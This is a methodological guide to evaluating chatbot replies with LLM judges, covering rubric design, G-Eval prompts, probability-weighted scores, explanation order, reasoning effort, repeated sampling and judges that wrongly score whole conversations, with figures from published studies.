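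| Original, 5 points | 0.15 / 0.95 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.19 / 0.91 |
| Original, 7 points | 0.15 / 0.95 | 0.31 / 0.95 | 0.18 / 0.96 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning, 5 points | 0.06 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.87 |

Detailed instructions made GPT-4o much less sensitive to trivial edits. Moving from a three-point scale to a five-point scale raised reliability on all three criteria, which is partly expected because a finer scale can record smaller differences. Moving to seven points improved reliability little further, and the variation for coherence rose to 0.31.

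The other judges didn't all follow this pattern. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions increased the variation on all five criteria in the test, including from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness. A team that changes its judge should therefore test the rubric again.

The benefit of detailed instructions doesn't contradict what Hu and colleagues found, because more detail can make a judge's scores steadier without changing what influences them. Steady scores can also be wrong, since a judge that always preferred longer replies could do well on both of these figures. For a new rubric, a five-point scale with a description of each point is a reasonable starting choice. If the team already has human ratings on a three-point scale, using the same scale makes the comparison simpler.

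### Yes/no checks for one conversation

A rubric can also consist of questions that apply to a single conversation. For the restaurant request, these might be:

- Does the reply recommend a place to eat?
- Does it recommend a place that suits a vegetarian?
- Does it confirm that the user can go on Friday?

Reply A passes all three checks, B fails the second, and C fails all three. The checks need careful wording. If the second were "Does the reply avoid recommending a steakhouse?", C would pass it because it recommends nothing.

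*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) used 1,712 checks of this kind to test voice assistants on 452 conversations, almost four per conversation. People talked to an assistant for three to eight turns until it made a clear mistake, then wrote down what a correct final reply would have to contain or avoid. In one type of conversation, the user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe. All the assistants tested received the same history, and a judge model compared the text of their final replies with the checks.

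The judges agreed closely with people who graded replies by the same checks:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.811 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.765 |

These values are well above those for general quality ratings, such as the 0.51 for coherence in *Dialogue SWE-Bench*. The data differ, but item-specific checks are also an easier task. To rate consistency, a judge has to notice the allergy, remember it and realise that it rules out an almond cake. With an item-specific check, a person has already done most of that work, and the judge only has to look for nuts in the recipe.

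Someone must write new checks for every conversation. This is practical for a fixed test set that a team uses many times, but not for scoring thousands of new conversations a day. The checks also cover only what their writer thought of, so a reply could pass all of them and still be rude.

Teams must also decide how many checks a reply has to pass. Gosai and colleagues required all of them. The best assistant, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met 82.5% of the checks in an average conversation but met all of them in only 54.7% of conversations. The strict rule makes sense for the vegetarian user, because confirming the booking for Friday doesn't make up for choosing a steakhouse.

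### Listing faults before giving a score

One way to combine general criteria with specific checks is to give the judge a fixed list of possible faults and ask which ones the reply has. Mendonça and colleagues did this with GPT-4, collecting 122,648 assessments of single replies in 10,000 dialogues from SODA, a dataset written by GPT-3.5.

One prompt tells GPT-4 to identify every fault in the reply and ignore faults in the earlier dialogue. GPT-4 then gives an overall score from 1 to 5 with a comment of at most 25 words. The prompt also includes one example with faults and one without. Each assessment cost about one US cent, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human rating.

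In one dialogue, a customer wants a completely new haircut. The stylist suggests starting with a shorter style and adds that they can always go longer if the customer changes their mind. GPT-4 reported a failure of common sense and gave the reply a 2. For the chatbot's developers, knowing what was wrong with the reply is more useful than knowing its score.

GPT-4 also complained about things that Mendonça and colleagues didn't consider faults. For example, SODA had replaced many names at random to make them more diverse, and GPT-4 objected when a pronoun didn't match the new name. The researchers gave such complaints their own categories so that anyone using the data could filter them out. This is useful in other rubrics too, because a judge without a suitable category may file an unwanted complaint under one that matters.

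GPT-4 found no fault in 74.6% of the replies. The most common faults were poor coherence (6.9%) and poor engagement (6.5%), and most of the replies faulted for engagement were vague or unhelpful, such as "ok". GPT-4 gave 80.7% of replies the top score of 5, so at least 6% got a 5 despite having a listed fault. A team that uses this format should check whether the scores are consistent with the listed faults.

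To validate the lists, Mendonça and colleagues had three people rate each of 200 of the assessments. The table shows all the categories and how often a majority of raters accepted GPT-4's assessment. Some replies had several faults, so the counts add up to more than 200.

| Fault | Meaning | Replies in the sample | Accepted by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Contradicts or ignores earlier information | 43 | 77% |
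| Commonsense | Lacks common knowledge or logic | 16 | 73% |
| Repetition | Repeats earlier information | 18 | 61% |
| Fluency | Has typos or grammatical errors | 5 | 100% |
| Antisocial | Is unsafe or inappropriate | 4 | 100% |
| Non-textual | Contains narration or other text that nobody would say | 3 | 100% |
| Engagement | Lacks an expected behaviour or emotion | 47 | Not tested |
| Assumption | Infers something the dialogue doesn't establish | 18 | Not tested |
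| Gender pronoun | Uses an unexpected pronoun | 1 | Not tested |
| Other | Has any other problem | 0 | – |
| No fault | | 61 | 92% |

On average, the raters accepted 86% of GPT-4's assessments, but they often disagreed with one another (mean kappa 0.36). If GPT-4 counts as wrong only when all three raters rejected its assessment, the figure rises to 88% for coherence and 83% for repetition. The result for repetition may also reflect a mistake in the published rater guidelines, which define repetition as inferring information that isn't in the dialogue and give the actual definition of repetition under fluency.

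In most of its errors in this sample, GPT-4 reported a fault that did not exist. Mendonça and colleagues prefer this to missing real faults, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a fault that GPT-4 missed. That holds if someone reviews the reported faults, but if the team only counts them, false alarms make the chatbot look worse than it is.

The sample also probably makes false alarms look more dominant than they are, because GPT-4 listed a fault in about 70% of the sampled replies, compared with 25% of the full set. The raters rejected 5 of the 61 "no fault" assessments. At that rate, GPT-4 would have missed faults in about 6% of the full set, which could easily equal the number of false alarms. Five cases are too few for a firm estimate, but a team validating its own judge should include plenty of replies that the judge considers fault-free.

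To check the overall scores, five people rated another 100 replies. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with their average ratings. The raters then saw GPT-4's list of faults, but not its score, and could change their ratings. The correlation rose to 0.82. Most of the changes were downward, which suggests that the raters had overlooked some faults. But they may also have deferred to GPT-4, so 0.73 is the fairer measure of how well it rates replies.

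### Combining the answers to several questions

A team that gives each reply several scores may still want one number for comparing chatbots. Hashemi and colleagues trained a small neural network to produce that number. They tested the method on whole conversations, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but the design would also work for single replies.

The judge, GPT-3.5, answers nine multiple-choice questions, each in its own prompt. Eight cover naturalness, four aspects of sources and citations, redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. For each question, the system records the probability GPT-3.5 gives to every possible answer, not only the one it chose. For naturalness, for example, it might record a probability of 0.6 for a score of 3 and 0.3 for a score of 4.

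All these probabilities form a list x, which goes into the network. Leaving out constant terms, the calculation for human rater a is:

h₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ) x)

h₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ) h₁)

predicted answer probabilities = softmax((V + Vᵃ) h₂)

The matrices W₁, W₂ and V hold weights that all raters share. The matrices marked with *a* hold adjustments for one rater, who may be unusually strict or care more than others about citations. The function σ lets the network learn relationships that aren't simple sums, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions, and then trained it further to predict satisfaction alone.

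The training data were 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For the final test, 13 of these people had 223 real conversations with three chatbots and rated their own satisfaction. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Prediction based on | Error | Pearson correlation |
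|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's answer on satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same answer, adjusted by the network | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to all nine questions, adjusted by the network | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5's direct answer was less accurate than always guessing the average. Adding the eight detailed questions and adjusting for individual raters both helped considerably. Without the adjustments, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.20.

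However, the very low errors call for caution. When ratings vary by about 0.8 points, a prediction that correlates with them at 0.35 must have an error of at least about 0.75, so the reported error of 0.42 can't come from the same pooled ratings as the correlation. The correlation is the safer measure, and 0.35 is modest.

When the network also had people's answers to the eight questions, it predicted satisfaction well (last row of the table), so the questions covered much of what mattered to users. The weakness was in GPT-3.5's answers, which barely correlated with the raters' answers on redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns (0.03 to 0.06). A team with a disappointing overall score can make the same comparison. If people's answers to the detailed questions predict their overall ratings but the judge's answers don't, the team should improve the judge or its prompt before rewriting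 the criteria.

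## Evaluation steps and the calculation of the score

A rubric defines what to score. The prompt can also give the judge a procedure to follow, and the script that runs the judge has to turn its output into a number. The G-Eval method (Liu et al., 2023) covers both steps. Teams still build judges on it, although part of it no longer works with some newer models.

### Inside a G-Eval prompt

A G-Eval prompt has five parts. The table shows what each contains in the published prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot's reply is.

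| Part | Content in the engagingness prompt |
|---|---|
| Task introduction | The judge will receive a conversation between two people, one possible next response and an interesting fact that the response concerns. It should rate the response on one metric. |
| Criterion | Engagingness, from 1 to 3. A 1 is generic and dull. A 2 is somewhat interesting, for example because it offers an opinion. A 3 is very interesting or presents an interesting fact. |
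| Evaluation steps | (1) Read the conversation, the fact and the response carefully. (2) Rate the response from 1 to 3 according to the criterion. (3) Briefly explain the rating, referring to specific aspects of the response and the conversation. |
| Input | The conversation history, the fact and the response, each under its own heading |
| Form | The heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", then "Engagingness:" with nothing after it |

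In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues write the task introduction and the criterion, add the line "Evaluation Steps:", and let the model write the steps. They call this automatic chain of thought. The name is slightly misleading, because chain of thought usually means reasoning that a model writes about a particular problem before answering it. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps before it has seen any reply, and the same steps go into the prompt for every reply.

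Step 3 of the engagingness prompt requires an explanation, but the form allows only scores. Because the prompt ends with "Engagingness:", the judge will probably write a number and stop. Any explanation it adds would come after the number and so couldn't affect it. Anyone who reuses the prompt can fix the contradiction by deleting step 3 or adding room for an explanation to the form.

The steps also add almost nothing to the rest of the prompt. The judge would have read the conversation and applied the criterion anyway. The steps for rating the coherence of news summaries are more specific, but one doesn't match the criterion. Liu and colleagues define coherence as good structure and organisation, while the generated step is to check whether the summary covers the article's key points. A well-organised summary that omits a key point could therefore lose marks for coherence. Generated steps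 can change the criterion, so they are worth reading before use.

Steps written by hand can be more useful. For the consistency of the restaurant chatbot's replies, they might be:

> 1. List everything the user has said that limits what a good answer can be.
>
> 2. Check the recommendation against each item on the list, using the facts the chatbot had.
>
> 3. Choose the score whose description fits the worst conflict you found.

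These steps direct the judge to message 1, where the user mentions being vegetarian. But they only make sense if the judge can write the list down, which a "scores ONLY" form doesn't allow.

### Averaging over the possible scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the next token is the rating, the model might give "2" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.35.

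The simplest way to get a score is to take the most likely rating, but Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with this. On some tasks, the ratings bunch on one number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they hardly distinguish good texts from mediocre ones. The models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts end up tied. G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible score *s* by its probability *p(s)* and adds up the results:

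score = Σ p(s) · s

At the time, users couldn't see GPT-4's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 1, the model picks each token according to the probabilities it has calculated, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

Here are invented results for two replies, each rated 20 times for engagingness.

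| | Ones | Twos | Threes | Most common score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 2 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Second reply | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1.60 |

The first reply's average score is (2 × 1 + 11 × 2 + 7 × 3) / 20 = 2.25. The most common score is 2 for both replies, but the first has the higher average.

An average of 20 samples still has some sampling error. The first reply's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.62, so the standard error of their average is about 0.14 (0.62 divided by the square root of 20). Another 20 runs could easily produce 2.1 or 2.4. A gap of 0.1 between two replies would therefore mean very little, but the gap of 0.65 in the table is much too large to be sampling noise. Halving the standard error would take 80 runs instead of 20.

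The average can also hide disagreement between runs. If the judge takes the user's vegetarian diet into account in only 10 of its 20 runs, the steakhouse reply might get ten 1s and ten 3s for consistency. Its average would be 2, the same as for a reply with twenty 2s, so the script should save the individual ratings as well.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on SummEval, a set of 1,600 human-rated news summaries. It raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties. By their account, the Kendall measure counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement, so a judge that gives many texts the same score avoids being wrong about their order.

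*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from replies to user prompts. Its experiments used 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test set that marks the better reply in each pair, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. In the single-scoring tests, a judge rated each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 9. The judge earned a point if it gave the preferred reply the higher score and half a point if it gave both the same score.

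| Judge, without an explanation | Test set | Most likely score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Across four judges and several kinds of prompt, including pairwise ones, the weighted score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain much of the difference. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the weighted score was right in 72% of those. A finer scale did not remove the need for weighting, because the most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs when the scale had 99 points instead of 9.

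Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the score, which subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low rating. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. For the first reply in the example, it is √((2 × 1.25² + 11 × 0.25²) / 20), or 0.44, which lowers the score from 2.25 to 1.81. A reply with fifteen 2s and five 3s also averages 2.25, but its cautious score is 2.03 because it never got a 1. The cautious score improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.4 points on RewardBench and 0.2 on MT-Bench. It might help more with faults that a judge notices only occasionally, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

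### How well G-Eval did on Topical-Chat

Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with earlier methods on Topical-Chat, the set of 360 human-rated replies. They reported that G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.588 when it used GPT-4 and 0.585 when it used GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval, the trained yes-or-no model from 2022.

The figure for UniEval is probably wrong. Zhong and colleagues, who built UniEval, reported an average of 0.577 on the same data.

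| Method | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| UniEval, according to Liu and colleagues | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
| UniEval, according to Zhong and colleagues | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |

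The likely cause is a mix-up between measures. In the G-Eval paper, the caption of the results table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, but the column symbols stand for Pearson and Spearman. The low UniEval numbers look like Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than Spearman correlations for the same data. If so, GPT-4 beat UniEval by about 0.01 instead of 0.17, and UniEval was ahead on coherence and groundedness.

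G-Eval was not much more accurate than the best trained method on this test set, but it was far easier to set up because it needed a written prompt and no training data.

GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 on Topical-Chat, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the dataset is relatively easy for G-Eval. That fits the wide gap in quality between its human and machine replies. On summaries, GPT-4 was clearly better, averaging 0.514 against 0.401 for GPT-3.5.

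Chiang and Lee also ran G-Eval's official code on the GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released for the summaries, and got quite different correlations from those in the G-Eval paper.

### Whether self-written steps help

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the steps only on summaries, so their results aren't evidence about dialogue. GPT-4's average Spearman correlation on SummEval was slightly higher with the steps (0.514) than without them (0.500). The largest improvement was for fluency, from 0.483 to 0.506, but Chiang and Lee found that the released G-Eval fluency results came from a prompt without the steps.

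Chiang and Lee ran the missing test on Topical-Chat, comparing prompts with and without the evaluation steps. They used ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) as the judge because few people had access to GPT-4. They kept the task description and criteria the same but varied how the prompt asked for the rating. Each score was the average of 20 samples. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, calculated over all 360 replies.

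| Steps | Output requested | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Score only | 0.393 | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.311 |
| No | Score only | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.358 |
| No | Free answer | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
| Yes | Score, then explanation | 0.554 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.555 |
| No | Score, then explanation | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 |
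| No | Analysis, then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

The evaluation steps made no significant difference to the correlation for naturalness, coherence or engagingness when ChatGPT gave only a score, and they lowered it for groundedness. But the correlation for groundedness was slightly higher with the steps (0.685 against 0.666) when Chiang and Lee computed it separately for each conversation history. When ChatGPT also had to explain its scores, the steps slightly raised the correlation for the other three criteria and slightly lowered it for groundedness.

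The same model did benefit from the steps when rating summaries. Its correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.450, though its correlation for fluency fell from 0.361 to 0.319. Chiang and Lee suggest that steps don't help consistently because they often just paraphrase the criterion. The steps in the engagingness prompt clearly do this.

*Fusion-Eval* (Shu, Wichers and colleagues, 2023) tested a more elaborate plan on Topical-Chat. The judge received each reply with its scores from two helper measures. A language model wrote the plan, which assigned the helpers to criteria and listed steps for the judge. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the plan raised the Spearman correlation only slightly for coherence (from 0.683 to 0.697), engagingness (0.722 to 0.728) and naturalness (0.649 to 0.651).

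Groundedness improved more, from 0.643 to 0.709, but the steps may not be the reason. For this criterion, the plan included an instruction to use a helper, BLEURT, a trained measure that here compared the reply with the fact and the conversation. BLEURT alone reached 0.638 for groundedness. Using the right helper could explain the whole gain.

The case for letting the model write generic evaluation steps is weak for dialogue. A team with human-rated replies can test its prompt with and without the steps in an afternoon, and leave the steps out if the correlation with the human ratings doesn't change.

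### Explaining before or after the score

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. An explanation after the score may still help someone check the results.

It is therefore odd that ChatGPT's ratings improved so much when Chiang and Lee asked for the score first and the explanation second. Without evaluation steps, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.408 to 0.524 for naturalness and from 0.358 to 0.580 for groundedness. They suggest that a model that has to justify its rating tends to pick one that is easier to justify.

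The free-answer prompt replaced the "score only" form with a question, such as how engaging the reply was on a scale from 1 to 3. ChatGPT still mostly answered with a bare number, yet the correlations rose by similar amounts. The wording of the final request apparently mattered in itself, at least for this model.

Analysing the reply before scoring it produced the highest correlations on three of the four criteria. These figures may be wrong, because the same four numbers appear in a second table of correlations calculated separately for each history. The two calculations should not agree to three decimal places on every criterion, so one of the rows is probably a copying mistake. Chiang and Lee recommend asking for an explanation but don't consider either order clearly better.

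Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*, studied how the order affects the scores. They collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with four to six dialogues and at least one known problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Four GPT models rated each set as a whole from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), using six output formats with ten trials per format. The table gives the average scores for three formats that describe the required fields in words.

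| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 6.18 | 6.76 | 7.99 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Putting the reasons before the score raised the June version of GPT-4's score from 3.26 to 5.34, although it gave similar reasons in both orders. The November version's scores barely changed. Every set contained a problem, so the harsher scores could be more accurate, but Chu and colleagues didn't compare them with human ratings.

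Chu and colleagues' prompt also included special rules, such as giving a high problem score even if only one aspect had an issue. On the one set they tested without these rules, most scores fell and the score differences between formats shrank. They take this as a sign that a judge follows such rules better when it writes its reasons first.

Asking for the reasons first doesn't always make a judge stricter, however. Chu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and the average was 3.66 with the reasons first and 3.27 with the score first. A team should not change the order halfway through a comparison, because the new output format alone could make a new version of its chatbot appear better or worse.

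Writing an explanation first can also narrow the spread of probabilities used in probability weighting. Wang and colleagues measured this spread for GPT-4o on RewardBench, with the score scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one. A judge that has just written that the steakhouse reply ignores the user's diet will put nearly all the probability on a low score. In another run, it might praise the reply for being specific and put nearly all the probability on a high score. The probabilities after a single explanation don't reflect how much the score could vary between runs.

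Including an explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 85.1% with the most likely score, but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the weighted score. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with the weighted score fell more, from 79.3% to 72.7%.

This seems to conflict with Chiang and Lee's advice to ask for explanations, but the two studies averaged differently. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per rating and used the probabilities that followed it. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 complete answers, each with its own explanation, so their average also reflected the variation between explanations. A team that wants finely graded scores from a judge that explains first should therefore sample several complete answers.

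### Judges that reason before answering

Many newer models write a long internal chain of reasoning before the visible answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares these "thinking" models with non-thinking ones as judges. The thinking judges were more accurate, even when the non-thinking ones received worked examples, rubrics or reference answers. They were also more consistent in tests of bias (about 91% against 85%).

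How much reasoning helps depends on the model. In an experiment in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judge models had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. On easy comparisons, most became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. These results don't show whether the verdicts became more or less accurate.

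*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their maths answers to an AI assistant from Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The judges decided whether each student had met two or three yes-or-no criteria, for 2,100 decisions in total. Three trained people made the same decisions, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The table shows Cohen's kappa for single runs at different settings of reasoning effort.

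| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.713 | – |
| Low | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| Medium | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

Accuracy rose with reasoning effort overall, but not for every judge. GPT-5.4 became much more accurate with a little reasoning, but hardly improved when given more. The two smaller GPT models did worse with low effort than with none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed the same at every level. The highest setting is not a safe default, so a team should try two or three settings on its own rated replies.

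None of these studies compares a reasoning judge with and without self-written steps, so whether the steps help current models is an open question. They probably add little, because a reasoning judge can work out a procedure for the particular reply, and a step such as "read the conversation carefully" doesn't improve on that. Steps can still matter if they contain a decision the judge couldn't guess, for example that a restaurant counts as unsuitable unless the chatbot's facts mention vegetarian dishes.

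### Whether token probabilities are available

The formula in G-Eval works best with the model's actual probabilities, because these have no sampling error and need only one run. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request them from Gemini models, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. The model returns logarithms, so a value of −0.654 for the token "2" means a probability of e^(−0.654), or 0.52.

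The probabilities of the valid scores may not add up to 1, since other tokens get some of the probability. If a judge gives "1" a probability of 0.08, "2" 0.52 and "3" 0.35, these add up to 0.95 and the weighted sum is 2.17. Dividing 2.17 by 0.95 gives the correct average of 2.28. Without this step, a judge that sometimes starts its answer with a different word would seem to give lower scores.

Many recent models don't provide these numbers, or provide them only with reasoning turned off. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Reports from developers fill in some of the details:

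| Model | What developers report |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Returns probabilities, even when the developer enforces a fixed JSON output format |
| GPT-5.1 | Returns them with reasoning set to "none", but not with an enforced JSON format |
| Other GPT-5 models | Many reject the request with an error that reasoning models don't support it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Returns them, according to one user |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | Return none |

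The OpenAI rows come from two threads on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* and *GPT-5.1/5.2*. The Gemini rows come from *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's forum.

Support can also disappear without warning. In another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro started failing that day. Another user added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning probabilities. Before building a judge on token probabilities, a team should send a test request with its exact model, reasoning setting and output format. The script should also stop if the probabilities are missing, instead of silently using the plain score.

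### What repeated sampling gains

If token probabilities aren't available, a team can run the judge several times and average the ratings, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how much the ratings vary between runs.

In Frohn's study, repeated runs of the same judge agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, so taking the majority verdict of several runs changed little.

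| Judge, none or minimal reasoning | 1 run | 3 runs | 7 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.720 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to seven produced no gain above 0.02, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. If a judge model misapplies a criterion in one run, it will usually misapply it in the others too. Frohn also cites an earlier study by Xue and colleagues, in which five runs improved agreement with people by less than 1% on rubrics with two to four points.

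These results come from clear-cut criteria and majority votes, and a majority vote discards the finer differences that an average keeps. Open-ended judgments vary much more. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs on MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

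Averaging repeated ratings can reduce this kind of noise, and the first few ratings bring most of the benefit. With the spread in the engagingness example, a single rating has a standard error of 0.62. Averaging five ratings reduces it to 0.28, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.14. Chiang and Lee found that their correlations varied little with the number of samples once there were at least five. A small test, running the judge five times on about 50 replies, can help decide how many ratings to collect. If nearly all the ratings are the same across runs, one run per reply is enough.

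A judge can give stable ratings that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models rate each response three times from 0 to 100. The study reports how often all three ratings are identical and, separately, how well their average agrees with people.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a common way to make ratings repeatable, but it can reduce accuracy. Frohn measured a kappa of 0.564 for a single run of GPT-5.4 Nano at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. The kappa for GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 0.668 to 0.756, while those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. A low temperature also makes averaging less useful, because the samples become nearly identical. When Chiang and Lee lowered ChatGPT's temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation for the coherence of summaries fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with G-Eval's score-only prompt. The correlation changed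 much less with prompts that asked for an explanation.

Adding reasoning can cost less than adding runs and give a higher kappa. At Frohn's prices, 1,000 calls to GPT-5.4 without reasoning cost $3.22, so running each one seven times cost about $22.50, which gave a kappa of 0.714. Running each one once with low reasoning effort cost $3.95 and gave 0.760.

If the goal is to compare chatbots rather than rank individual replies, it's usually better to spend the money on rating more replies than on rating each reply several times. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) used a judge based on G-Eval, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rating 6,000 customer-service replies from each chatbot on four criteria. If the ratings for one criterion have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 6,000 replies has a standard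 error of about 0.013, even with whole-number ratings and one run per reply. Rating 300 replies 20 times each would take the same number of calls, but the standard error would be at least 0.04 if most of the variation came from differences between the replies.

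## When the judge rates the whole conversation instead of the last reply

Running a judge several times reduces random noise, but it doesn't help if the judge scores the wrong text every time. For example, a judge asked to rate a single reply may give a score that partly reflects the chatbot's earlier messages.

In the restaurant conversation, the chatbot responds to the user's new job with "Congratulations! How is it going?" Suppose it had written "Congratulation! How it is going?" The user still understands the question and gives the same answer, and the chatbot later recommends the vegetarian restaurant (reply A). Reply A is just as good, so its score shouldn't change. If the judge lowers the score because of the earlier grammar mistakes, it is rating the whole conversation instead of the last reply.

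A clumsy reply deserves a low score, but a judge that rates the whole conversation also takes points off every later reply. A developer who sorts replies by score to find the ones that need fixing will then waste time on good replies.

### Which earlier messages should count

Much of the history should affect the score. Reply B, the steakhouse, is bad only because the user mentioned being vegetarian in message 1, so the judge is right to mark it down. The chatbot's own messages can matter too. If it had already recommended Green Table and the user had been there, recommending it again would be a fault in the new reply. A useful test is whether a sensible user would think less of the new reply because of the earlier message. They would because of the message about being vegetarian, but not because of the grammar mistake.

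A judge can also make the opposite error of ignoring the history and giving reply B a high score. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a change to a GPT-4 prompt that guards against this. The new prompt instructs GPT-4 to consider how well each assistant addresses the user's question instead of evaluating the response in isolation.

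Some purposes call for rating the whole conversation. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores complete emotional-support conversations on five qualities. One is whether the user accepts and uses the chatbot's suggestions, which nobody can tell from a single reply.

### What researchers have reported

There is little published evidence for this error. Several prompts contain instructions that would prevent it, but no study seems to have measured how much a bad earlier turn lowers the score of a good reply.

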